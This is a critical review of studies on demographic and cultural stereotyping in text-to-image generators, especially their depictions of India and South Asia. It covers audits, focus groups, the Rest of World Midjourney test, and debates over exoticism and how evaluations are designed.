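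In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of each of several household objects. They repeated the prompts with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa" added, then used CLIP to find which continent's pictures each original picture most resembled. All of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens most resembled the North American pictures.

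Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, did much the same for people with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote 136 prompts of the form "a front-facing photo of a person from India", covering six continents, 27 countries and several genders, and made 50 pictures for each. They compared prompts by averaging the cosine similarity of all 2,500 pairs of pictures, one from each prompt. Pictures of "a person" were closest to those of people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and furthest from those of people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). The averages for Asia and Africa were both a little over 0.4, compared with 0.71 for Europe. Pictures of "a person" were also slightly closer to those of a man (0.64) than a woman (0.59).

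Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, used human ratings instead of CLIP. Each of 540 participants in 27 countries saw 80 pictures of ten common things, including a house, a road, a wedding and a kitchen. Half the pictures came from DALL-E 2 and half from Stable Diffusion, and half of the prompts named the participant's country. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected that thing in their own surroundings. When the prompt didn't name a country, the average rating was 2.39. The United States scored highest at 3.35, which was consistent with the other audits, but India came second with 3.24, well ahead of Canada (2.82) and Japan (1.95), and ranked first for DALL-E 2 alone.

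A purely Western default doesn't easily explain this result. Some of the ten things, such as weddings and festivals, may have come out looking Indian. But participants rated images only for their own country, so those in India may also have been more generous with their marks. There were only about 20 participants per country on average, and Indians who work on English-language survey sites may live in more Westernised surroundings than most. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is also of little use for judging the rest of South Asia, because the researchers left out Bangladesh (two responses), Pakistan and Nepal (one each) and Sri Lanka (none).

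The survey also casts doubt on CLIP as a judge. When choosing which of two pictures better reflected a country, CLIP matched participants' choices only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That test matched pictures with text, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan compared pictures with pictures and found that the scores agreed well with their own visual judgements. The large gaps they found, such as the one between the United States and Papua New Guinea, are probably real, but small differences between countries are less reliable.

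### When the prompt names a country

In the survey, naming the country in the prompt raised the average rating from 2.39 to 3.49. DALL-E 2 gained more than Stable Diffusion (1.44 points against 0.75). India's rating rose by only half a point, to 3.74, partly because it started high. A good rating doesn't rule out exoticism. Participants judged one picture at a time and saw only two from each generator for a given subject and type of prompt, so they could rate a street scene highly without learning that the generator produced little else. The prompts also asked for a "typical" house or dress, which favours the most familiar version.

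Bianchi and colleagues looked for stereotypes that persisted when the prompt contradicted them. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "an African man and his fancy house", the man stood by a simple hut or a broken-down building. Changing the house to a "mansion" made no difference. "A wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but did not change the house. When the man was American instead, the house was grand for each of these prompts. Even with OpenAI's safeguards, DALL-E gave "an African man" a plainer and more worn house than "an American man". When the prompt put both men beside one house, the house was in good condition.

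Like the sarees produced for "suits", these pictures contradict the prompt, so a few of them show that the failure happens, but not how often. The researchers made 100 pictures for many of their prompts, but for the houses they mainly present striking examples, which they defend as a way to make people aware of the risk. None of their main examples is Indian. The closest to exoticism, as this report uses the term, is the prompt for the face of "an exotic person", which produced darker skin and non-European ornaments even when the researchers added "from diverse cultures".

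Ghosh and Caliskan accidentally found sexualised pictures when Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacked out some of their results. All their prompts had asked for front-facing photographs, yet many pictures of Latin American, Egyptian and Indian women emphasised the breasts and hips. They scored the pictures with a detector whose categories include "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for pictures of women from Venezuela, 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom.

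The pattern is strong for Latin America and weak for India. The researchers counted pictures as sexualised when the "sexy" score exceeded the "neutral" one, and India's neutral average, 0.77, was much higher than its sexy average. Egypt (0.28) scored below the United States, and Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored below the United Kingdom, so the paper's title, which refers to women of colour generally, is too broad. The scale is also unclear, because the paper describes the scores as probabilities across five categories, but India's two averages alone add to more than 1.

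The same study found signs of flattening, the reduction of a varied culture to a few symbols. Pictures of people from Bangladesh, Egypt and Ethiopia varied much less than pictures of Americans or Germans.

### Three thousand pictures from Midjourney

The most detailed early figures on India came from journalists. In October 2023 Rest of World published *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, by Victoria Turk, which tested Midjourney, a popular commercial generator. The team prompted it for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. The street prompts named each country's capital city. The team made 100 pictures for every combination of subject and country, 3,000 in all.

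Of the 100 pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, and almost all the men looked over 60, with wrinkles and grey or white hair. Ninety-two wore a turban or something like it, and most had prayer beads and a Hindu forehead mark. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said many resembled a *sadhu*, a Hindu holy man, but their clothes were too elaborate for one. Muslims, about 14% of Indians, were noticeably absent. At least two people wore Native American-style feathered headdresses, evidently because English uses "Indian" for both groups.

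Most of the Indian women had covered heads and wore saffron colours. They were also younger than the men and at least two steps lighter on a six-step scale of skin colour, as were the women generated for China, Indonesia and Mexico. Some Indian houses looked like Hindu temples, the streets of New Delhi often had rubbish and smog, and the food came on silver platters.

With 100 pictures per prompt, these proportions are fairly reliable. If Midjourney had kept producing Indian people under the same conditions, the share with turbans would probably have stayed between about 85% and 96%. The classification is less reliable because the journalists judged age, dress and religious signs by eye.

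Images of the other countries also repeated stock features. Ninety-nine of the 100 Mexicans pictured wore a sombrero or similar hat, most Nigerian houses were run-down, and Chinese food often came with three chopsticks. The United States was also stereotyped, with the national flag in all 100 pictures of "an American person" and 84 of the 100 pictures of American food. No picture of a person from the other five countries included a flag. Ninety-four of the 100 Americans were women. American houses were gothic timber buildings that looked haunted.

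The American results are evidence that generators reduce Western cultures to a few signs too. Midjourney seems to have exaggerated whatever was associated with a national label, and the word "American" may well appear with flags in captions. But the signs were not equivalent, because the turban, beads and great age made the typical Indian a religious figure from the past, while a flag indicates little about how an American lives. That fits the older tropes, although the haunted houses show that Midjourney could make America look antiquated as well.

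Midjourney may also have been an extreme case. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* that developers of other tools were making serious efforts to vary the images, though none had found an effective remedy.

### Why the audits could not identify the cause

An audit of generated pictures can show that a stereotype exists but not where it came from. When a generator failed to give an African man the mansion requested in the prompt, there were several possible causes. LAION may have contained few pictures of rich Africans at home, or many whose captions gave the owner's name but never used the word "African". The text encoder may have handled the combination badly, or guidance may have pushed the picture towards the most common scene. Bianchi and colleagues found that Google Image Search returned an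 African man in front of an ornate house, so suitable photographs existed on the web, but they did not check whether the generator had been trained on any.

Ghosh and Caliskan thought the sexualised pictures at least partly reflected bias in LAION, and suggested that human annotators had added their own biases. Annotators probably didn't bias the captions, which LAION took from web pages. The people who rated pictures for attractiveness are a more likely source, because the filter built from their ratings favoured captions mentioning women.

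Girrbach and colleagues later tested the link between training data and output directly, but got a clear result only for gender. For thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in LAION-400M with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between categories. The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not white. Statistical evidence is therefore missing for the claim that skewed pictures of Indians in the data produce skewed ones in the output, although the gender result makes it more likely.

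Even a close correlation does not show how changing the training data would change the output. OpenAI's filtering of DALL-E 2's training data came closer to showing this. Rest of World reports that when the company filtered out sexual and violent images, it removed more images of women than of men, and the generator then produced more men. OpenAI reweighted the remaining images to restore the balance. The early audits included no such experiment for nationality, which would require training the same generator twice with different pictures of India. Outsiders could not attempt this with Midjourney, which did not answer Rest of World's questions about its training data.

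## South Asian focus groups judge the images, 2023

The first audits relied mostly on CLIP, survey participants or journalists to judge the images. Qadri and colleagues, four researchers at Google, instead showed generated images to people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well and asked what the generators got right and wrong. They presented the results in June 2023, a few months before Rest of World published its Midjourney figures.

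### How the study worked

The researchers recruited through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. They received 219 replies, invited 52 people and enrolled 36: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and 8 for Bangladesh. Members of the diaspora could take part, but people who worked for a major technology company or knew the country only as tourists could not.

Each participant attended two 90-minute sessions, three weeks apart, with people from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures in the media and looked at sample generated images. They then suggested prompts in a survey and listed festivals, landmarks, artists, historical figures and stories that a generator should recognise. A companion paper, *Towards Globally Responsible and Human-Centered Text-to-Image Evaluations* (Qadri, Shelby and Denton, 2023), describes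 the resulting collection of more than 500 prompts.

For the second session the researchers settled on 120 prompts based on these suggestions, sometimes merging several into one. They changed "A day in Lahore", which might have produced pictures of daylight, to "People spending their day in Lahore". They assigned each prompt at random to two of four generators (2022 versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti) and kept the first two pictures from each. Participants each wrote comments on four or five prompts before a group discussion. That made 480 pictures but at most 180 sets of comments, so on average fewer than two people wrote comments on each prompt.

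### Subjects the generators did not recognise

Participants expected accuracy for subjects with an established appearance, such as Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore, and for details such as cricket equipment, but they did not expect a single correct picture of, say, a South Asian family.

The generators often depicted South Asian subjects inaccurately. *Heer Ranjha* is a Punjabi folk tale about two lovers, but the pictures showed only a man. A Pakistani participant said he looked like a stereotypical north Indian monarch, whereas Ranjha comes from a farming family. For Baitul Mukarram, the national mosque of Bangladesh, Parti produced a generic mosque with a green dome that looked nothing like the real building. DALL-E's "woman in the style of artist Sadequain" had none of the Pakistani painter's distinctive calligraphy. Participants thought the generators depicted north Indian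 monuments such as the Red Fort better than Pakistani or Bangladeshi ones, and they found Sherlock Holmes easy to recognise.

These are the study's firmest findings, because anyone with a photograph of the mosque can check them. The reasons for the failures are less clear. When the researchers combined a garment and an artist in one prompt, for example, the generator could have failed on either. The monarch suggests that DALL-E associated the words "Heer Ranjha" with something vaguely Eastern and invented the rest.

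When a generator failed to produce a kalamkari print, a traditional Indian textile design, an Indian participant argued that success might be worse. Easy mass production, the participant said, could push the people who make such textiles further into obscurity.

### Which culture appears by default

When a prompt didn't specify a culture, participants usually saw a dominant culture in the images. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches from both Imagen and Parti. "Children eating fried street food in Varanasi" named an Indian city, but the images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E included children whom the paper variously calls light-skinned and white-skinned. In India, a light-skinned child is not necessarily white, so the churches are the better example.

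The early audits had found a similar Western default, but participants also noticed that India often stood for all of South Asia, even when the prompt named another country. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates protesters killed in 1952 while demanding official status for Bengali, contained Hindi lettering. Pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War of 1971 showed men in turbans, who looked to one participant more like Indian soldiers than Bangladeshi ones. Indian troops did fight in that war, but few Bangladeshis would choose men in turbans to represent it.

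Participants thought the images showed upper-caste and northern Indian culture by default. The prompt "Indian food" produced only dishes they associated with the north, and "Indian houses of worship" produced mostly Hindu ones. "Indian cultural dancers" produced Bharatanatyam, which one participant considered an upper-caste form, and bhangra, which she associated with men. It did not produce giddha, a women's dance. Bharatanatyam comes from Tamil Nadu, in the far south, so the dance images support the point about caste but not the one about region.

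Qadri, Shelby and Denton suggest testing for these nested defaults by making a prompt gradually more specific, from "A person in a marketplace" to a South Asian person, a Bangladeshi person and finally a Bangladeshi woman. Much of the earlier work compared only a neutral prompt with one that named a group, which could detect the Western default but miss the Indian one.

### Four tropes

Participants also objected to pictures that showed roughly the right subject but reduced it to a cliché. Qadri and colleagues interpreted these clichés through Stuart Hall's idea of a regime of representation and sorted them into four tropes.

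Participants in all three countries raised the depiction of poverty. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets and a few rickshaws, while a Pakistani participant had wanted the city's markets, old frescoes and pre-independence woodwork. Another complained that pictures of Pakistani cities showed old-fashioned open markets but never upscale modern ones. Frescoes and carved wood would not resolve that complaint, because they would make Peshawar look richer but no more modern. An Indian participant said that the homes of Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, might well be poor, but that the pictures wrongly made them look dirty.

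The evidence for exoticism is weaker. Most of the examples participants gave, including snake charmers, cows in the street and postcards of tribal women in silver jewellery, came from older media. Their main objection to the generated pictures was the narrow range of colours, which one Pakistani participant called "gaudy". But the prompt under discussion was for a painting of "Queer South Asia" with symbols of queer culture, which nearly amounts to requesting rainbow colours.

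The same participant compared the pictures with early photography, especially colonial photography. The participant said that for about the first hundred years, photographers set their lighting and developing processes for white bodies, so darker people came out badly. The participant found the "ill-defined generic dark bodies" in the generated pictures uncannily similar. This complaint concerns exposure, unlike the one about *The People of India*, which concerned costume and captions. It is also one person's impression, and the figures could have been indistinct partly because the prompt asked for a painting.

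The third trope was of Dalits as disempowered, and all the quoted remarks about it come from one Dalit academic. She found that "Daily life of a Dalit person" produced images of dirt and hardship, with none of the songs, dances or celebrations that are also part of Dalit life. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced the upper-caste version of the festival. The generators therefore either showed Dalits as destitute or removed what was distinctive about them. It is unclear whether other Dalits would agree with her. Later caste audits used many more images.

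Pakistani participants described the fourth trope, which reduces Muslim life to religion. The strongest example is "Political protest in Pakistan", because the prompt did not mention religion. All the men in those pictures wore shalwar kameez, most had prayer caps, and nobody wore Western clothes, which are common in Pakistan. In the published pictures of "A Family Celebrating Eid", Stable Diffusion put headscarves even on the children. Pictures of an "Islamic city" focused on mosques.

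These tropes closely match the bad media portrayals that the researchers had asked about three weeks earlier. The generators may have learned from the same media, or participants may have noticed these tropes because they had recently discussed them. Mixing unlabelled real photographs with the generated pictures would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Why the researchers asked people

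Qadri and colleagues used focus groups because they thought that metrics picked in advance by researchers, such as a skin tone classifier, would miss what mattered locally. American research on bias tends to look at skin tone and gender, whereas these participants also looked at caste, class, region and nationality, which they judged from clothes, lettering and the condition of houses. Paid raters could partly solve the problem, but they usually answer fixed questions and may not know the culture, so many would presumably see nothing wrong with Hindi lettering in an image of Language Day.

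In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who judges the images, though not in South Asia. People in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia made over 65,000 annotations of real photographs and of images from two generators that are now outdated. Outsiders often accepted rural scenes and rudimentary buildings as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia when people from the region did not.

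CLIP had a similar weakness. Its score for how well a picture matched a region could be two to five points higher for heavily stereotyped generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia than for real photographs. A developer who used that score to pick the most "African" picture might well pick the most clichéd one. Still, the overall differences between locals and outsiders were mixed for generated pictures. Locals seem better at spotting particular clichés, but not necessarily at judging the pictures in other ways.

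The companion paper recommends using focus groups to work out what large tests should measure, not to replace those tests. This recommendation seems right for a study of this size.

### Who took part, and what they saw

All the participants spoke English, none was over 54, and many were academics. The main text reports 17 academic researchers among 36 participants, but a table in the appendix lists 26 academics among 45, so the exact share is uncertain. Such a group is well placed to notice a missing painter, but people from other backgrounds, such as rickshaw drivers, might have objected less to the rickshaws in the images.

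The researchers also controlled what participants saw. They kept the first two pictures from each generator, which prevented them from selecting the worst ones, but they had already tested the prompts and tried to avoid any that failed for reasons unrelated to culture. Participants could not reword a prompt to see whether a problem went away. The researchers did not vary the prompts one word at a time, so they can't say which word produced a turban. They call the study "community-centered" rather than participatory because they made the final decisions about the pictures.

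A further complication is that the researchers worked for Google, which made Imagen and Parti. One of the four, Remi Denton, was also an author of the Imagen paper. The study includes failures by both models, such as the churches and the Dhaka mosque, but all the pictures it prints to illustrate the tropes came from Stable Diffusion or DALL-E. The researchers did not set out to compare models, so this does not mean that Google's models avoided the tropes.

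Later studies have addressed some of these limits. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka rewrote prompts themselves during four-hour workshops. The Indian participants who asked Stable Diffusion for women in suits had also chosen their own prompts. *Going PLACES* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes more than 26,000 examples of failures collected with communities in the Global South, with a focus on secondary cities.

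### Newer generators and the problem of disagreement

All four generators are now out of date, so their failures are not evidence about current products, but more recent tests suggest that at least the first failure persists in newer generators. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu what a picture of certain local objects had to include. They then checked 50 pictures of each object from five generators, including GPT Image-1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev. The pass rate was 18% for the board game pallanguzhi, 12% for the white and gold Kasavu saree, 10% for the mridangam drum and zero for Kerala's racing snake boat. A picture had to meet every criterion to pass, which is a strict standard, but some of the errors were basic. Every picture of the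 drum lacked the black circle on its head, except for those by GPT Image-1.

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested how Imagen 3, GPT-Image, Flux 1.0-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large depict social customs in ten countries, including India. Raters who had grown up in each country found that the pictures missed cultural expectations 44% of the time on average. For instance, a picture of a Hindu wedding might lack the sacred fire. But the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on how well a picture matched its prompt was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

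Disagreement like this is a problem for anyone who wants communities to set the standard. *Back to the Communities* (2025) argues that members of a culture are the best judges of what is appropriate, but allows for uncertainty and dispute. In the 2025 workshops, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues recorded a Pakistani participant defending pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying the generator should represent the culture and not a small minority. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from modern society. A third thought ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. Many of these disagreements are about what a picture is for, so recruiting more people would not necessarily resolve them.

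Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues disagreed about a third of the pictures they discussed, and the researchers left highly contested criteria off their lists. Turning local judgement into an automatic score requires someone to settle such disagreements. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) relies on one representative for each of three disability groups in Kenya and the United States. A model trained on each representative's ratings matched that person's ranking of new pictures more closely than CLIP did. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.50 for the trained models and 0.02 to 0.13 for CLIP, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The representatives had consulted their groups first, which gives them a better claim to speak for others than the lone Dalit academic had in 2023. But each model still learns one person's ratings,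 so the score leaves out the views of any members who disagreed.

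## Indian focus groups and the definition of exoticism, 2023 to 2025

In focus groups held between October and December 2023, Ghosh and colleagues let 25 Indian participants suggest new wordings for the prompts when the images looked wrong. Some of the images barely changed, which led the researchers to name a new kind of representational harm.

### How the groups worked

The researchers recruited adults through their own social networks and notices in public places. Participants had to identify as Indian, and either have grown up in India or have spent no more than ten years outside it. Of the 25 participants, nine came from the south and only four from the north. Seventeen used generative AI several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of five because they worried that people from the same region would simply agree with one another.

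Participants first wrote down prompts they wanted to try. While the group chatted about AI tools, the researchers picked out the most common requests, then ran them on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of everyone. Each prompt produced a grid of four pictures. Participants discussed the pictures, suggested follow-up prompts and considered whether they would show the pictures to non-Indians as a good representation of their culture. That last question may have led participants to favour flattering pictures, since people often want outsiders to see their country at its best.

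Because the pictures appeared live, nobody could discard inconvenient ones beforehand. The researchers then analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, labelling what people said line by line, without fixed categories, and building broader ideas from the labels. This is a good way to find a harm that nobody has named, but it doesn't show how many participants agreed, and an idea drawn from the transcripts can't be independently tested against them. The researchers have published the images, quotations and coding scheme for others to check.

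### From a family to a suit

The longest chain of prompts concerned women's clothes. For "Middle class Indian family", all four pictures showed a man with a woman. All the women wore sarees, while many of the men wore Western clothes. The prompt had not mentioned clothes, so the complaint at this stage was about how often sarees appeared. One participant pointed out that middle-class families don't always wear them.

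The follow-up prompts did mention clothes, but asking for "Western attire" still produced mostly sarees. Asking for "suits" produced jackets almost only on men, and "Indian women in Suits" produced only sarees. Requests for Indian women in modern or non-traditional clothing failed in the same way. One participant found the results "so demeaning".

The men's jackets show that the word "suits" had some effect and that the word "Indian" did not cancel it. The failure came when the prompt combined Indians, women and suits. The last prompt is ambiguous because a woman's "suit" in India can be a salwar kameez, but "Western attire" has no such second meaning.

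These are still very small samples. If a quarter of the pictures generated for "Indian women in Suits" showed suits, a grid of four would contain none about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The complaints may also come mostly from one session. Based on the participants' pseudonyms and the list of group members, four of the five quoted remarks about sarees came from the same group of five women.

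Two other prompts were meant to move the picture away from rural India. One participant said "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced "just an iteration of results" for "Indian woman". South Bombay is very rich, but the generator may have learned little about it, because the city has officially been called Mumbai since 1995 and few captions may name its southern districts. An unfamiliar place name would leave the picture unchanged even if the generator only weakly associated India with villages.

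The images for "Indian people in America" are harder to excuse in this way, because North America was the most common location in the English captions that Basu and colleagues sampled. Participants still saw grassland and buildings that looked Indian to them. The buildings are better evidence than the grassland, which is also common in America.

The neon colours generated for "Indian market" belong to a different category, because the prompt did not ask for muted colours. One participant had seen markets brightly decorated in the evening, but never like this. Another said that illustrations can exaggerate colour more than real photographs. The prompt did not specify a photograph, so some of the neon may come from the style of picture rather than from any association with India. Comparing the colour saturation of images generated for "Indian market" and "Italian market" would show how much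 the word "Indian" added.

### What exoticism adds to stereotype

Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism as "the overamplification or overrepresentation of specific features or qualities of a culture" when a picture shows that culture in general terms, "often at the cost of culturally-accurate details". The term covers scenes such as a market or a street, which don't naturally fit the definition of stereotype they use because it is about the personal attributes of individuals.

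The definition doesn't mention persistence, although the researchers stress it when they describe the pictures, and later publications made it central. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) describes exoticism as stereotypes that remain whatever details the user adds, and reports tests of this idea on 13 countries. Ghosh's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (2026), most clearly distinguishes exoticism from the stereotyping found in earlier research, where generators filled in details that the user had left open. In exoticism, the same details appear even when the user has asked for something else.

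These two tests don't always agree. The neon market is exotic by the 2024 definition, but would be only a stereotype if the definition required persistence. This problem goes away if the tests are treated as separate measurements, with the first being how often a feature appears when the prompt leaves it open, and the second how far that share falls when the prompt asks for something else. Suppose that 90% of pictures of "an Indian woman" show a saree. If adding "in Western attire" cuts this to 5%, the user can easily correct the default. If it cuts it only to 85%, an Indian company that wants a picture of its saleswoman in a trouser suit will still get a saree most of the time.

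Ghosh and colleagues report as a new finding that images still showed a poor, rural India after prompts were reworded. This was new for India, but Bianchi and colleagues had already found that requests for an African man's mansion still produced images of a hut. Ghosh and colleagues cite the earlier result as a sign that exoticism may affect other cultures.

### Breakfasts, sarees and dancers

Ghosh and colleagues use "misappropriation" for details placed in the wrong cultural setting, and their main examples all mix details from different parts of India. The word usually means that a colonial power or other outsider has taken something from a culture.

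For "Indian breakfast", the generator put foods from several regions on one plate. Participants had expected each of the four pictures to show a different region's breakfast. A vegetarian from Gujarat also objected to what looked like fried eggs in every picture. Many Indians eat eggs, so that objection is about whose breakfast appears by default. The mixed plate is closer to the definition of exoticism, though a real guest at a hotel buffet could easily put one together.

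The people in "Indian couple" looked dressed for their own wedding. One participant thought they looked South Indian but wore sarees closer to northern ones. In other pictures, women wore what seemed to be Kanjivaram sarees, a silk type from the southern state of Tamil Nadu, draped in a northern style. The researchers call such mismatches deeply disrespectful. But women all over India buy Kanjivarams, and a woman in Delhi might well drape one in a northern style. A woman's face is an even less reliable guide to her region than her saree, and the researchers accept that readers may disagree with their participants about which region a face suggests.

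The dancers described earlier, with Odissi postures but the wrong headgear, are the most convincing case. The gold borders in the pictures reminded one participant of temple dances, and the researchers thought these features were closer to Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu. Another participant couldn't place the ornaments, calling them "generic stuff that Indian women put on their heads". The pictures would be a mixture whether they showed Odissi with the wrong headgear or Bharatanatyam with the wrong posture. Johnson and colleagues later left less room for such disputes by asking local residents what a correct picture had to include before anyone scored it.

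### Which India appears

The pictures for "Festivals of India" showed only Hindu festivals, and participants said these were northern ones. The pictures left out Durga Puja and Chhath Puja, which almost 200 million people celebrate in eastern India, and Pongal, which almost 100 million celebrate in the south. A participant from Kerala said that southern festivals rarely have so many bright colours. Pictures of Indian weddings showed the *sangeet*, an event most common at northern Hindu weddings, but no Muslim marriage ceremony or church altar.

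The four pictures are stronger evidence of a northern bias than of a Hindu one. The researchers put northern India's share of the population at about 28%. If the generator had depicted festivals in proportion to each region's population, all four would have been northern only 0.6% of the time (0.28⁴), compared with the 41% calculated earlier for four Hindu festivals. This assumes that participants matched the festivals to the right regions, which is uncertain because festivals such as Diwali and Holi are celebrated in more than one region.

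Images from other prompts fit the northern default less well. Participants noticed that *dosa*, a southern pancake, was missing from the breakfast images. But the dancers resembled those of eastern and southern India, and at least one participant thought the couple looked South Indian. The groups also had more than twice as many southerners as northerners, so they were more likely to notice when something southern was missing. Only one participant came from the Northeast.

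The safety filter introduced a different bias by allowing pictures of an "Indian God" with a bare torso but blocking those of an "Indian Goddess" as unsafe. One participant thought it penalised women's bodies for much less exposure than it allowed men.

Participants also compared images of rich, middle-class and poor Indian families. The faces were nearly the same, and the rich and middle-class families looked much alike, with large gold ornaments and good cloth. The poor families had smaller, duller ornaments, and one participant asked why only rich people were celebrating. One participant noticed darker skin in the poor families but wondered whether she was imagining it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the generator gave a lower quality of service to the more than 232 million Indians classified as poor. That goes too far, because plain clothes and small ornaments are a reasonable response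 to the word "poor". The poor families' frowns are a stereotype, though, since poor families also celebrate weddings and festivals.

### Would a weak generator do the same?

Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out in December 2022, and generators of that period often failed to follow prompts that had nothing to do with culture. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), human raters counted two common faults. Entity neglect leaves something named in the prompt out of the picture. Improper binding puts a property on the wrong object, as when a request for a red car and a blue house produces a blue car. *GenEval* (2023), a test of how well generators follow prompts, scores this kind of binding separately from other skills such as counting and positioning objects.

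Both faults could have produced the pictures that participants saw. The absence of America from the pictures looks like neglect. If the generator also neglected "suits", the prompt was reduced to "Indian women", for which it usually produced sarees. On this account, the generator dropped parts of the prompt because of a general weakness that would affect prompts about any country, and the stereotype determined what it showed instead.

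The focus groups provide some evidence against this. Changing "rich" to "poor" altered the clothes, ornaments and expressions, and "suits" put men in jackets, so single words could change a picture of Indians considerably. But these may have been easy cases, because the training data probably contained many pictures of poor Indian families and of Indian men in suits. A generator might follow a word only when it fits a familiar kind of picture, whatever the nationality of the people shown.

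Asking for "American women in suits" would be a flawed control, because a generator would probably put American women in Western clothes even if the word "suits" had no effect, and some of those clothes might be suits. A fairer test would use a garment that is unusual for both groups, such as a kimono. Suppose a researcher makes 50 pictures each of "American women in kimonos" and "Indian women in kimonos". If kimonos are missing from about 30 in each set, the generator is bad at such prompts in general. If they are missing from 5 of the American pictures and 40 of the Indian ones, and most of those 40 show sarees, the association between Indian women and sarees is unusually strong. Repeating the test with "trouser suits" would then avoid confusion with the salwar kameez.

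Nobody in the focus groups ran a comparison like this. Bianchi and colleagues did compare African and American men, but they asked for the American to have a grand house, which the generator tended to give him anyway. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues later found that Stable Diffusion gave Americans the caps the researchers had requested but put feathered headdresses on Indigenous Americans. This is a better control than anything in the 2024 study, but baseball caps are also familiar in pictures of Americans.

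The distinction matters more for the remedy than for someone who wanted a suit and got a saree. If the problem was mainly poor prompt-following, it should have shrunk as generators improved, and the 2023 result would be weak evidence about the generators of 2026. If the problem was an unusually strong association, developers would need different training pictures or captions. Better prompt-following would also not help someone who types only "Indian woman" and wants to know what Indian women look like.

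### Better pictures on Google

One participant said that Google Search represented Indian culture better than the generated pictures did. Ghosh and colleagues infer that developers can't excuse the results by saying accurate pictures don't exist online, and Bianchi and colleagues had found the same for the African man's house. The participant's remark supports this inference, but it is one person's impression, and Ghosh and colleagues describe no side-by-side comparison.

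The captioned images used for training could still include too few suitable examples, even if the web has plenty of suitable photographs. A search engine can use the text around a photograph and rank the results, so a few good pictures are enough to fill the first page. A generator has only the pictures that passed its developers' filters, and their captions, like that of the accountant in Mumbai, may never mention India.

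One participant's explanation was that most of the training pictures of Indians showed sarees. Another thought that the pictures came mostly from white people visiting India, and that the generator repeated what these visitors saw. Both explanations are possible, but no one in the study examined the training data. The first doesn't require foreign photographers, since Indian wedding studios and saree shops also post many pictures of women in sarees.

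Participants also said that some of the pictures would have been accurate for an earlier India, which fits the old trope of a country frozen in time. They suggested building generators for particular cultures and subcultures, and showing a short notice that the pictures don't cover all of India. A notice would warn people who know little about the country, but it wouldn't make it easier to generate the pictures that are missing, such as one of a woman in a suit.

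### The same complaint in other countries

In 2025, researchers at three British universities tested a newer system, the image generator in Google's Gemini app, for the paper *Back to the Communities*. They first reviewed 27 studies and held online workshops with 34 people. They had planned to produce a standard test, but experts in the workshops warned against a universal checklist, so the researchers asked people to judge pictures of their own countries instead.

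The eight countries were Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. India was not included. The researchers wrote 13 prompts, such as a person in the country, a breakfast and a birthday party, and made three pictures per prompt for each country, 312 in all. A member of the research team from each country rated its pictures, then discussed them with people from the same culture, 16 people in total. The raters wrote down what they expected before seeing any pictures, which made it harder to adjust their standards afterwards.

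Five of the eight groups (Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) repeatedly complained that the clothes in the images, though from their cultures, were too heavily patterned, excessive and unlike what people of that age or region now wear. The Pakistani group thought the shalwar kameez, which many Pakistanis wear every day, looked like a theatrical costume. A Ugandan participant found the printed *kitenge* cloth exaggerated. The researchers call this exoticism, following Ghosh and colleagues.

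Several groups also found images that mixed neighbouring cultures. One outfit for Kazakhstan seemed to combine Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian elements. Pictures of Switzerland included Bavarian lederhosen. As with the Odissi headgear, only someone close to the culture noticed the error. The one German-speaking Swiss participant marked the lederhosen down, while the French speakers accepted them.

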